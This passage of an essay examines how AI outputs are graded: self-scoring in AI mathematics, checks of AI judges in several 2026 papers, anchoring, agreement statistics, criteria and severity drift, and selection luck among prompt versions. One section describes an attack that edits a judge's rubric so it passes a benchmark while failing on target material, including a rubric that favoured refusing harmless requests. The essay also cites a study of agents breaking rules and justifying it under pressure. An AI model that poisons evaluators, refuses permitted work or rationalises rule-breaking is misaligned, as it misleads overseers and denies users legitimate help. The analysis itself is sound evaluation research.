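| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Who judged the proofs | Participants, their chosen experts and the public | Blinded referees, then editors | Blinded referees |
| What counted as success | Each participant's own standard | At most minor revisions | Average correctness of 0.5 or more |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
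| OpenAI's model | Unreleased, with human help | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, alone | GPT-6 Astra, alone |
| OpenAI's result | 5 claimed | 5 passed | 7 correct |

The rounds used different problems, models and rules, so the difference between their results does not measure self-scoring bias. A stricter assessment in June could have cancelled out an improvement in the models, or easier problems could have hidden the effect of losing human help. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, also warns against pooling the June and October results into a single success rate. Some of its authors helped to develop the UCLA harness, a conflict of interest that the survey discloses.

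The blinded referees never graded the systems that the companies had assessed themselves. First Proof accepted only publicly available models in June, which excluded Aletheia (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Measuring the difference between company and referee grades directly would require both to grade the same proofs, as in the clinical trials with two assessors. A company could record its own grade for each proof before the referees reported, and First Proof could publish both sets of grades.

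In September, Jiang and colleagues ran a new system, Ansatz, on the June problems and recorded a pass on all ten. Many of them had worked on the UCLA harness, which passed on five of those problems. An AI verifier within Ansatz accepted nine complete proofs, and the researchers counted a partial answer to problem 3 as the tenth pass. They reported a proof of problem 4, on which every system had failed in June.

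The rise from five to ten doesn't establish bias either, because Ansatz used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept working on problems 3 and 4 past the original time limit. The researchers also intervened before the second attempt at problem 4. They turned off web search, but the solutions had been public since June and could have been in the newer model's training data. Jiang and colleagues state that their model-assessed results differ from expert validation. Sending the ten answers to the June referees under new animal names would measure that difference.

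### What refereeing costs

Thirty referees working for two days could spend about 1.5 person-days on each of the 39 proofs. ChatGPT took less than six hours to answer nine of the ten problems and cost $117 in total, so the experts' time was by far the scarcer resource. First Proof gave the referees modest research funding. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

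The meeting was faster than journal review, which typically takes half a year or more, according to the same article. First Proof published its verdicts nine days after testing ended, although preparation had started in March. A developer who changes a prompt several times a day can't wait three months, or even nine days, to learn whether each change helped. She can reasonably score her own drafts and save a blinded panel for the version she intends to use or publish. Until the panel reports, she should describe her result as provisional, as OpenAI did when it said its proofs had "a high chance" of being correct.

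Checking with a model costs far less, but it matters whether the model that wrote a claim also reviews it. In one experiment with a simpler version of Ansatz, Jiang and colleagues had the AI workers review their own intermediate results, using the instructions normally given to a separate verifier. The workers rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, including some on which a claimed solution depended. The number of solved problems fell from seven to six. The researchers did not choose the 206 results at random, so the rejection rate among all accepted results could be higher or lower. The verifier used the same underlying model as the workers, so both reviews could have missed errors that the model makes consistently.

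The volume of AI mathematics has since grown beyond what a meeting of thirty referees could handle. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems, 63% of which OpenAI claimed to have solved completely. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. At the June rate of 1.5 person-days each, refereeing all 372 results would take about 560 person-days. OpenAI supplied complete machine-checked proofs for 42% of them, so for those people need to check only that the formal statements match the original problems. Refereeing the rest would still take more than 300 person-days.

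## AI papers whose authors check their own AI judge

First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 proofs. AI papers often score thousands of outputs, so their authors use an AI judge and check a sample of its scores by hand. The check may fill only a page of an appendix, even when the paper's main results depend on the judge. Five papers from 2026 show how much these checks differ.

*RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored chatbots' replies to people caring for relatives, many of whom have dementia. Its judge, GPT-5-nano, answered 29 yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it missed signs of severe distress. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on maths problems using a judge that decided whether a solution met each item of a rubric made for that problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) had ten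 models plan chemistry experiments to identify a hidden reaction mechanism. Two AI judges scored the models' written reasoning, called traces, from 0 to 2 on four criteria.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, built DualGraph, a system that writes research reports, and compared it with rivals on benchmarks scored by AI judges. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave AI agents tasks in which the easiest way to succeed was to break a rule. GPT-4o rated how far each agent's reasoning made excuses for breaking the rule, on a scale from 0 to 5.

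| Study | Raters | Saw the judge's score? | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Three co-authors, then two outsiders and two clinician co-authors | Yes | 150 replies, plus 100 new ones | 88% to 95% approval; kappa 0.86 among authors, 0.75 between outsiders and authors |
| Xie and colleagues | Two authors | Apparently not | 664 rubric items from 100 solutions | 89.3% agreement, kappa 0.76 |
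| Kuroki and colleagues | One author, then two chemists | Chemists did not | 30 traces, then 60 | Chemists' rank correlations with the judges: 0.41 to 0.72 for traces, 0.58 to 0.92 for models |
| Shi and colleagues | Five annotators | Yes, with its reasoning | 254 criteria from 10 reports | 97.5% approval, AC1 0.95 |
| Jiang and Tang | Three annotators | Apparently not | 300 traces | 92.3% agreement, weighted kappa 0.817 |

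### Approving a score is easier than giving one

The annotators in the DualGraph study read each report without knowing which system had written it. For each criterion, they saw the judge's score and explanation and marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They marked 1,238 of 1,270 judgments reasonable. But someone who sees a 7 with a fluent explanation only has to decide whether a 7 is defensible, and a 6 or an 8 might be defensible too. The systems' scores are close (on one benchmark, DualGraph got 53.08 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro research agent got 52.54), so approval of the individual scores can't show that DualGraph is better.

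A visible score can also change what the rater thinks, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers who labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used those labels as the answer key for the same models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

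The workers failed comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without and worked no faster, so they weren't simply careless. They also felt more confident with suggestions. Some suggestions may have pointed out themes the workers would have missed, and such subjective labels make it hard to separate help from bias. Either way, their labels were no longer an independent test of the model.

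Anchoring can make a poor judge look good. If raters never object to a correct score, then

approval rate = 1 − (judge's error rate × share of errors that raters catch)

Annotators in the DualGraph study approved 97.5% of the judge's scores, but the study doesn't measure how many of the judge's errors they caught. The judge is wrong 5% of the time if they caught half its errors, and 25% of the time if they caught one in ten. The study could have measured this by changing twenty scores on purpose and counting how many of them the annotators objected to.

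A second AI judge used as the checker can also be biased by the first judge's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and Mercep, 2026) found that AI judges moved their ratings towards an earlier score even when it appeared only as background information. In a test with human-labelled categories, showing the judge an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made and turned 10% of its correct judgments into wrong ones.

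The RubRIX co-authors also saw the judge's verdicts. For each reply, they marked whether the judge had characterised it appropriately, so one mark covered all 29 questions. The judge quoted evidence only for the risks it flagged, on average between one and four per unrevised reply. A rater could check those quickly but had to go through the other questions to find a missed risk. Working separately, the co-authors approved 137 of the 150 verdicts. After reviewing them together, they approved 133, which suggests that a lone rater misses some errors.

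Both RubRIX kappas measure agreement between people. The co-authors largely agreed with one another about when the judge was right (kappa 0.86). The paper reports the judge's agreement with them only as percentages.

The paper's main result is that the judge's risk scores fell by as much as 98% when models revised their replies after reading its criticisms. In a separate exercise that is more informative about this result, clinicians among the co-authors compared 50 pairs of original and revised replies. They called the improvements in empathy and attention to distress "modest yet consistent" and also found some new inaccuracies. The clinicians assessed more general qualities than the 29 questions cover, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the 98% drop doesn't mean that the replies became almost free of risk.

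### Agreement when nearly everything passes

Raw agreement is especially misleading when nearly every verdict is the same. Xie and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash check whether their rubric items were valid, and it accepted 98.0% of them. Two authors then checked 100 items and agreed with the model on 92%. Someone who accepted every item without reading it would have agreed with the model about 98% of the time. If the model rejected two of those 100 items, as its overall rate suggests, kappa for the authors' check lies between −0.03 and 0.31.

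The same paper's main check does not have this defect. The judge and the authors agreed 89.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. This implies chance agreement of about 55%, so both must have used "satisfied" and "not satisfied" fairly often.

Shi and colleagues did correct for chance, but with a statistic called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. If p is the share of approvals, AC1 puts chance agreement at 2p(1 − p), while Fleiss's kappa puts it at p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.975, the first formula gives 0.05 and the second gives 0.95. Any two annotators gave the same verdict about 95% of the time, so

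AC1 = (0.95 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Kappa, calculated from the same counts, is between 0.02 and 0.07. The 32 objections fell on 29 different criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one of the five annotators objected. The annotators nearly always gave the same verdict, which is why AC1 is high, but they hardly ever objected to the same score, which is why kappa is low. A nearly perfect judge would produce this pattern, but so would annotators who rarely noticed the judge's mistakes.

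Jiang and Tang report raw agreement and a weighted kappa, which together give some indication of how large the judge's errors were. If "agreement" means identical scores, the judge differed from the majority of the annotators on 7.7% of traces. If all those differences were one point, the weighted kappa of 0.817 would require the scores to have a standard deviation of only about 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 1.6 to 4.8, so the scores in the sample probably varied much more. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical disagreement would be about three points.

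Such errors could matter for the paper's argument. Its rubric gives a 2 to an agent that breaks a rule because it is confused or has forgotten the rule, and a 5 to one that argues the goal justifies breaking it. The paper claims that weaker models tend to break rules for the first reason and stronger models for the second. A judge that confuses the two would be off by three points on that distinction. The full table of the judge's scores against the annotators' would show whether this happened.

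### Authors who share one reading of the rubric

The kappa of 0.76 in the maths study is good evidence that the judge usually applied the rubric as the two authors would, but weaker evidence about how anyone else would apply it. The authors may have decided in earlier conversations what counts as "correctly performed that reasoning step" without writing it down. Their agreement would then reflect those conversations as well as the rubric.

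The paper also doesn't report how often the two authors agreed with each other. If their own kappa was 0.78, the judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other, but if it was 0.95, the judge was clearly worse than a person. In a second test, the judge gave the same verdict 98.3% of the time when it graded the same solutions repeatedly, but it could have been repeating its mistakes.

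Xie and colleagues also compared the judge's scores with a standard they didn't control, whether the final answer was right. Solutions with correct answers satisfied 74.2% of the recommended steps, and solutions with wrong answers satisfied 24.7%. Some of this difference is built in, because a recommended step can contain the answer. In one of the paper's example rubrics, the last step is to state that the expression equals 10, the correct answer.

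RubRIX offers a rough test of whether outsiders read a rubric differently. The two outside researchers agreed with the authors less (0.75) than the authors agreed with each other (0.86). An unwritten understanding among the authors could explain this, but the two figures come from different replies, and the gap may be chance. The outsiders also judged the AI's verdicts. Having them answer the 29 questions themselves would have tested the rubric's wording better.

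Authors also know which results would help their paper. Goel and colleagues hid the models' names, which limits favouritism towards a particular model. But raters can still want the judge to work, and this could influence their ratings, much as a similar wish influenced the unblinded assessors in clinical trials.

### Tuning and testing on similar cases

Before their check, Jiang and Tang went through 50 ambiguous traces and adjusted the judge's prompt until its scores followed their criteria. They don't say whether the 300 test traces included those 50, but any overlap would have had little effect on the result. The judge agreed with the annotators on 277 of the 300 traces (92.3%). If all 50 tuning traces were included and the judge agreed on every one, it would still have agreed on 227 of the other 250 (90.8%).

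Similarity between the two sets is harder to allow for. Traces from the same tasks and models tend to contain the same kinds of excuse, and a prompt adjusted for those may fail on new excuses from agents in other settings. The 92.3% therefore supports using the judge within this study more than elsewhere. The annotators also followed the judge's rubric, so their agreement can't show whether an agent's written reasoning reveals why it broke the rule.

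Items from the same output are also similar, so a sample of them carries less information than the same number of independent items. None of the papers reports how strongly the errors within one output are correlated. If the correlation were 0.2, the 664 items in the maths study would be equivalent to about 310 independent ones, using Kohli's formula for effective votes on the items from each output. DualGraph's 254 criteria, which come from only ten reports, would be equivalent to about 43.

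### Why a ranking can be better than the scores behind it

The chemists in the experiment-planning study worked under the best conditions of the five studies. They scored the traces separately, without knowing which model wrote each trace or what score the judges gave it. They rated two criteria: whether the proposed experiment tested the difference between the likely mechanisms, and whether the model predicted how the results would differ. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two raters ranked the traces in the same order.

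| | 60 single traces | Averages for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions: chemist and chemist | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Predictions: each chemist and the judges | 0.59 and 0.72 | 0.86 and 0.92 |
| Design: chemist and chemist | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Design: each chemist and the judges | 0.41 and 0.54 | 0.58 and 0.82 |

In most rows, agreement is much higher for the models' averages than for single traces. Averaging shrinks a judge's random error, but not any bias towards a particular model. If the random error on one trace has a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the 0 to 2 scale, the standard deviation falls to 0.24 for an average of six traces and to about 0.05 for an average of 120, the number in the main analysis. A judge that often scores single traces wrongly can therefore rank models well, as long as any bias it has is the same for every model.

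The chemists agreed less about the models' averages for experiment design than about single traces, perhaps because averaging can't help much when models are nearly equal. Both judges gave top marks for design to 21 of the 48 traces that neither had written, and none of the 48 got a zero from both. With only ten models, the 95% interval for the chemists' agreement runs from −0.26 to 0.91. Kuroki and colleagues therefore treat their evidence on experiment design as tentative.

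*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested the idea on a larger scale, with 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Five AI judges compared the same answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 had kappas of only 0.30 and 0.27 with the voters, yet each ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters. The low kappas are partly due to the voters' own inconsistency, since each comparison had a single vote.

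But GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, ordered only 21 of the 36 pairs as the voters did, barely better than guessing. More verdicts would probably not have fixed this, because on 16 of the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear preference, Luna did not reliably agree with them at any sample size tested. The voters aren't always right, so this shows a difference in preferences more than a lack of skill. Still, a judge's errors may not cancel out. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, AI judges favoured systems built on language models so strongly that they reversed the human order of two whole groups of systems.

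The chemists' results also apply only to the kind of output they rated. When the researchers instructed nine of the models to follow the four reasoning steps in the rubric, the judges' average scores for predictions rose for all nine, but no model became clearly better or worse at identifying the mechanism. The charity's developer made the same kind of change to her assistant's prompt. Her two versions are far more alike than ten models from different companies, so a judge that ranks those ten correctly may fail to identify the better of her versions.

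### Why authors do the checking

Authors often have little choice but to check their own judge, because a small team can't easily find outsiders with the right expertise. The two chemists, for example, were labmates of the researchers and worked unpaid. The people who wrote a rubric also know best what they meant by it, so they are the right raters if the purpose is to find out whether the judge follows their intentions. They should check the judge before asking anyone else to spend time on it.

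How much a weak check matters also depends on what the paper claims. Xie and colleagues used their judge for training but measured the main benefit by accuracy on maths problems with known answers. Their smaller model's average accuracy was 3.57 points higher than with an earlier rubric method, and errors in the judge's rubric scores can't have inflated that figure. In the RubRIX and DualGraph papers, the main results are AI judges' scores, so readers need stronger evidence that the judges are right.

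### A small check that would answer the objections

Two outsiders and one author could do most of what these five checks omit. The author first finalises the rubric and the judge's prompt, then draws 100 new outputs, with equal numbers from each system and enough low-scoring ones to test whether raters can recognise them. All three people score every output alone, using the written rubric, without seeing the system's name or the judge's score.

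The pattern of agreement helps locate the problem. If the two outside raters disagree with each other, the rubric is probably too vague. If they agree with each other but not with the author, the rubric probably leaves out something the author had in mind. If all three people agree and the judge differs, the judge is at fault. The paper should report the full table of scores and the same kappa for every pair of raters, including pairs with the judge. It should also report the average gap between the judge's scores and the people's scores for each system, because a gap that favours one system could change the ranking.

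A table of scores can show differences that a rank correlation does not. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators, compares human and model scores for the fluency of summaries. People gave the top score of 5 in 88% of their ratings, while Gemini-Flash gave it in 1%. After the researchers added four examples to the prompt, Gemini-Flash gave it in 68%.

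If 100 outputs are scored pass or fail, with 88% agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.76, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.89. At five minutes per output, each person would need a little over eight hours. The charity's developer has only twenty answers, which two grant officers could each score in under two hours. At the same agreement rates, her interval would run from about 0.48 to 1, so she could detect a very poor judge but couldn't confirm that a judge is good.

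## Developers whose criteria changed while they graded

Checking an AI judge against outside raters requires a finished rubric, because outsiders can only apply written criteria. But developers often can't finish a rubric until they have graded some outputs, and grading more can lead them to change it again. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners and named it criteria drift.

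### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

The nine participants were software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants, all with experience building products on language models. They worked on a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known entities from each tweet and wrote a sentence about each entity. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

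The researchers studied how people used EvalGen, their tool for building automatic checks. GPT-4 first suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. It then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either short programs or instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those grades. Participants had up to 40 minutes with the tool and didn't have to grade all 100 outputs. Some stopped after ten, while others kept grading for up to ten minutes.

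EvalGen measures the match with two numbers. Coverage (C) is the share of the outputs the user graded bad that fail at least one check. The false failure rate (F) is the share of the good outputs that fail at least one check. The tool combines them as

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + (1 − F))

Before the user study, Shankar and colleagues tried this on two other tasks, using criteria they had chosen themselves. On product descriptions, the checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 0.66. On summaries of medical calls, they caught only 33% of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones, for an alignment of 0.48. Automatic checks can therefore match a person's grades poorly even when the criteria don't change.

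### New criteria and new meanings

Shankar and colleagues saw participants' criteria change in two ways, both in the same five people. Sometimes a participant came across a new type of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide that Shankar wrote with the engineer Hamel Husain, gives the example of a support assistant that passes refund requests to a human, as company policy requires. The developer may realise only after reading several conversations that this frustrates customers, even though those conversations would have received full marks under a rubric based on the policy.

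At other times, participants reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with even one that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Hashtags caused similar trouble. Some outputs copied a hashtag such as #justdoit, while others dropped the symbol and listed "Nike" where the tweet had #Nike. One participant had to reconsider whether the second kind was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others disagreed. One wanted Nike left out, and the other wanted it included without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that looked for the # character, but its results matched only the second person's grades.

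Another participant twice gave a thumbs down to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with their earlier grades. Consistent grades can therefore hide a change of mind, and they would still score well on a measure of how well a rater's scores repeat.

At the end, participants rated the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 to 7, where 7 was best. ("Assertions" are the automatic checks.) Their ratings were 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, an average of about 3.8. These ratings don't establish whether criteria drift was responsible for the low scores. The five people whose criteria drifted gave an average of 4.0, and the other four gave 3.5. If the participant who reconsidered hashtags is counted with the first group, the averages become 3.5 and 4.3. Some of the dissatisfaction came from GPT-4 misinterpreting a criterion, which more grading could not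 fix.

### Can anyone settle the criteria in advance?

Shankar and colleagues argue that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. People need criteria to grade, but they find out what their criteria are by grading. The researchers doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had worked for an hour or two beyond the 40 minutes they had, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and different behaviour would lead to different criteria. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep raising questions about what a rule means.

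The study was too short to test that reply, and the argument fits some criteria better than others. A word limit doesn't depend on what the model writes. The proper-noun criterion didn't have to change either, since the two participants could have kept it and recorded that the model often failed. A reader who sees only the grades can't tell whether they realised they had never needed every entity to be a proper noun, or relaxed the criterion so that the model could meet it.

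Either way, scores from different months stop being comparable. If a developer reads "considers an alternative" more generously in June than in March, the assistant's score rises even though the assistant hasn't changed. A new criterion usually lowers scores, because it gives answers another way to lose points. Keeping the rubric's wording fixed helps only partly, since a rater can reinterpret a criterion without editing it. The charity's developer is especially exposed to this, because every new prompt produces a new kind of answer that can shift her criteria.

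### When the criteria stay the same but the marker gets stricter

Severity drift is a change in how strictly a rater applies the same criteria. Exam boards have reason to worry about it because marking thousands of essays takes days, and a pupil's mark shouldn't depend on which day the marker read the essay.

A change in a rater's criteria is hard to detect from marks alone. If a rater's average mark falls on Thursday, the rater may have become stricter or Thursday's essays may have been worse. ACER's *The Analysis of Rater Effects* shows how to separate the two, using data that Congdon and McQueen collected from 16 raters and 8,296 pupils. Two randomly chosen raters marked each pupil's writing, and the second didn't see the first one's marks. Because the random pairs connect all the raters, a statistical model can estimate each rater's strictness and the quality of each piece of writing.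 Estimating strictness separately for each period then shows whether it changed.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, studied five periods of essay marking and found that raters drifted towards the mean. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that individual markers' accuracy varied significantly over time, with similar changes among novices, experienced markers and team leaders.

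The drift is often small. *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) used checks from England's 2008 national writing test, in which markers scored sample scripts that an expert panel had already marked. Most groups of markers stayed about equally strict. But on the shorter writing task, experienced markers became a quarter of a mark more lenient by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark. Both groups had started out too strict, so the drift brought them closer to the experts' marks. A developer's scoring could improve in the same way, but her later scores would still be higher than her earlier ones for work of the same quality. The markers knew they could lose their jobs for poor marking, so people scoring without supervision may drift more.

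Over longer periods, a rater's past strictness is a poor guide to their future strictness. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020) followed the markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individuals' severity and consistency were not stable. In a large testing programme, such changes can have little effect on results. A study summarised by the scoring company Measurement Inc. found some drift in essay marking, in different directions for different traits, but its cumulative effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales spanning at least 432 points. Such programmes use many markers, so individual changes partly cancel out, which can't happen when one developer does all the scoring.

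### The same teeth a week later

A simpler way to measure drift is to have a rater score the same work twice. Bains, Hirkani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of a Novel Grid-Based Dental Rubric as an Effective Assessment Tool*, did this with 36 cavities that dental students had drilled in artificial teeth. Two examiners marked them the traditional way, by looking at each tooth and giving an overall mark out of 20. Two others used a rubric to mark them out of 15. Seven days later, all four marked the same teeth again under new labels, without access to their earlier marks.

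The table compares each examiner's two rounds. The last column converts the average change to a 0 to 10 scale.

| Examiner | Method | Correlation | ICC | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall mark | 0.278 | 0.265 | 0.13 |
| 2 | Overall mark | 0.545 | 0.396 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Rubric | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Rubric | 0.641 | 0.600 | 0.45 |

Examiners 1 and 2 were unreliable for different reasons. Examiner 2 ranked the teeth fairly similarly both times but showed severity drift, giving 1.14 fewer marks out of 20 on average in the second round, which lowered the ICC but not the correlation. Examiner 1's average hardly moved, but the marks for individual teeth changed so much that the two rounds had little in common.

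The examiners with the rubric were more consistent, and Bains and colleagues recommend it for that reason. But different people used the two methods, so the rubric examiners may have been more consistent anyway. The rubric also did not clearly prevent severity drift. Examiner 4's average changed by 0.45 points on the 0 to 10 scale, not much less than examiner 2's. If the charity's developer drifted by half a point between grading two versions of her assistant, that could account for a large part of the 1.2-point gain she saw.

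### Editing an AI judge's rubric

A developer who edits an AI judge's rubric can change the judge's standards without noticing. Developers usually guard against this by testing the edited rubric on a benchmark of human-labeled examples and accepting it if the judge's verdicts match the labels as often as before.

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that an edited rubric can pass this test and still make the judge much worse on other material. Their judge, Qwen3-14B, picked the better of two responses. They measured how often it agreed with human choices on a benchmark and on a separate target set, which represented the material a developer would use the judge on in practice.

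The researchers then tried to make the judge less accurate on the target cases. They asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to improve the rubric using real mistakes from the benchmark and target cases that the judge had got right but that were presented as mistakes. They didn't tell DeepSeek-V3 that the second group was mislabelled, so it revised the rubric to fix both. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, kept only rubrics that did at least as well as the original on a sample of the benchmark, and chose the one that did worst on a sample of the target cases.

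In the worst case, the judge's accuracy on the target set fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is little better than guessing. Its benchmark accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6%.

Ordinary editing reduced the judge's accuracy far less. For comparison, the researchers also tested rubrics rewritten without feedback about accuracy and rubrics tuned only to do well on the benchmark. The table shows how much each method changed the judge's accuracy on the four target sets, in percentage points.

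| Target set | No feedback | Tuned to the benchmark | Chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Real | −4.7 | −1.5 | −9.5 |
| Helpfulness, Creative | −2.9 | −0.9 | −4.6 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | −2.4 | +2.4 | −27.9 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF | −2.1 | −4.7 | −7.1 |

The 27.9-point loss therefore shows how much a benchmark can miss when someone is looking for its blind spot. A developer tidying her wording should expect a much smaller change, but even a loss of two to five points could hide a difference between two similar prompts or be mistaken for one. The rewrites without feedback scored slightly higher than the original rubric on every benchmark and lower on every target set.

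Reading the new rubric carefully may not reveal the harm. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the harmful rubrics to the originals. One of the harmful rubrics defined the safest response as the one that said least, which sounds prudent but favoured refusing even harmless requests. A majority vote of three judges reduced the worst loss only from 27.9 to 25.7 points, and requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark didn't reduce it at all. A developer who edits her judge's rubric should therefore test it on human-labelled examples of her own material, such as grant proposals, rather than rely on a general benchmark.

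### Separating drift from progress

If saved answers get different scores when they are scored again, the difference must come from the scoring. Suppose the charity's developer builds a second assistant, which checks the budgets in grant applications. In March she scores version 1 and gets an average of 5.8. In June she scores version 5 on the same applications and gets 7.0, an apparent gain of 1.2 points.

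She kept version 1's answers from March. In June she scores them again, blind and mixed with version 5's. Version 1's answers now average 6.5, while version 5's again average 7.0. The gain splits into two parts:

apparent gain = drift + progress

7.0 − 5.8 = (6.5 − 5.8) + (7.0 − 6.5)

1.2 = 0.7 + 0.5

More than half of the apparent gain comes from drift in her grading. The control can also show progress that drift has hidden. If she had become stricter and given the old answers a 5.2, the real gain would have been 1.8 points.

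She has to rescore the saved answers rather than run version 1 again, because the company that supplies the underlying model may have updated it since March. The old answers should also look unfamiliar to her. Bains and colleagues waited a week and changed the labels to achieve this, and a three-month gap should be safer still.

The 0.7 combines severity drift and criteria drift, but the scores for each criterion can help separate them. If scores on all five criteria rose by about the same amount, she has probably become more lenient overall. If nearly all of the rise came from "considers an alternative", she has probably changed her mind about what counts as an alternative.

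The remaining 0.5 points are only an estimate of progress. Given the rater error calculated from the intelligence reports, comparing ten answers per version can reliably detect only gaps of about 1.0 point or more. Detecting a 0.5-point gap would take about 44 answers per version, since (3.3 / 0.5)² ≈ 44. Part of the 0.5 may also be luck if she picked version 5 because it scored highest.

Her June criteria may also suit version 5 because she developed them while reading its answers and those of the versions just before it. She can no longer grade as she did in March, but if she saved the March rubric, someone else can score both versions with each rubric. If version 5 wins under both, her result doesn't depend on the change in criteria. If it wins only under the June rubric, she has to argue that the June criteria are better, which may well be true if she has learned what the charity needs.

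School testing has a precedent for this control. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a US statewide reading and writing test in which the second year's raters might have been stricter or more lenient than the first year's. The researchers had the first year's test papers scored again and used the results to adjust for the difference before putting both years on the same scale.

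### The case for one expert

In hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), Husain and Shankar advise most small and medium-sized companies against adding raters when criteria change and raters disagree. They recommend appointing one subject expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as good. This might be a psychologist for a mental-health chatbot, or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. The expert can listen to colleagues but has the final say, which avoids long arguments over labels. Husain and Shankar suggest that if a team needs five experts to judge one interaction, the product's scope may be too broad.

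The hashtag dispute shows why it can make sense to let a single expert set the criteria. One participant wanted Nike left out and another wanted it included. Averaging their grades would give every such output half marks whether or not it included Nike, so the score couldn't help a developer improve the assistant. Someone has to decide what the product should do. A single expert can also revise the criteria the same afternoon a new problem turns up, while a panel would have to meet and retrain.

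Husain and Shankar also expect the expert's criteria to drift. In *AI Evals* they advise against writing a detailed rubric before reading examples, because reviewers focused on a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it. They recommend starting with about 100 varied records of the system's work, annotating at least the first 30 without AI suggestions, and continuing until new records stop revealing new kinds of failure. If a larger organisation uses several annotators, they recommend measuring their agreement with kappa. They describe their advice as opinions about what works in most cases.

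This is good advice for deciding what to fix next. It is weaker support for claiming that one version is better than another, because a single expert's scores are unreliable and may drift without the expert noticing. Husain and Shankar recommend keeping 40% to 45% of the expert's labelled examples for a final test of an AI judge. But that test measures whether the judge agrees with the expert's labels. If the expert's standards have changed since the labelling, a judge that passes will apply the old standards.

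One person can own the criteria while others share the scoring. The charity could have its most experienced grant officer write the rubric and settle disputes about what it means, while two colleagues use it to score a sample of answers without seeing the officer's scores. Where they disagree with the officer, the officer would decide whether to correct the score or clarify the wording, and date the change. Before comparing versions, all three would rescore some old answers along with the new ones. The colleagues need to do this as much as the officer does, because raters can drift in the same direction, as the markers in England did.

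## Choosing among prompt versions by one's own 0 to 10 scores

Even if the charity's developer fixes her rubric, applies it equally strictly every day and has no favourite among her prompts, her scores can still show progress where there is none. Suppose she writes twenty versions of the grant assistant's prompt, scores ten answers from each version on a 0 to 10 scale, and keeps the version with the highest average. That version may be better than the others, but luck has probably also raised its average.

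### Twenty equally good versions

How much luck matters depends on how far off her scores usually are. The study of intelligence reports implied a typical error of about 1.2 points for one rater's score. Averaging ten answers divides that by √10:

1.2 / √10 ≈ 0.38 points

A version that deserves an average of 6.5 will therefore often get 6.1 or 6.9. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the chance that a given version scores less than 1.82 standard errors above the average it deserves is 0.966. The chance that all twenty do is 0.966²⁰, or about one half, so there is about an even chance that the luckiest version's average is at least 1.82 standard errors too high.

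The average for the luckiest version is slightly higher than this midpoint, because occasionally a version is very lucky. For n versions it is

expected maximum = ∫ z × n × F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(z) dz

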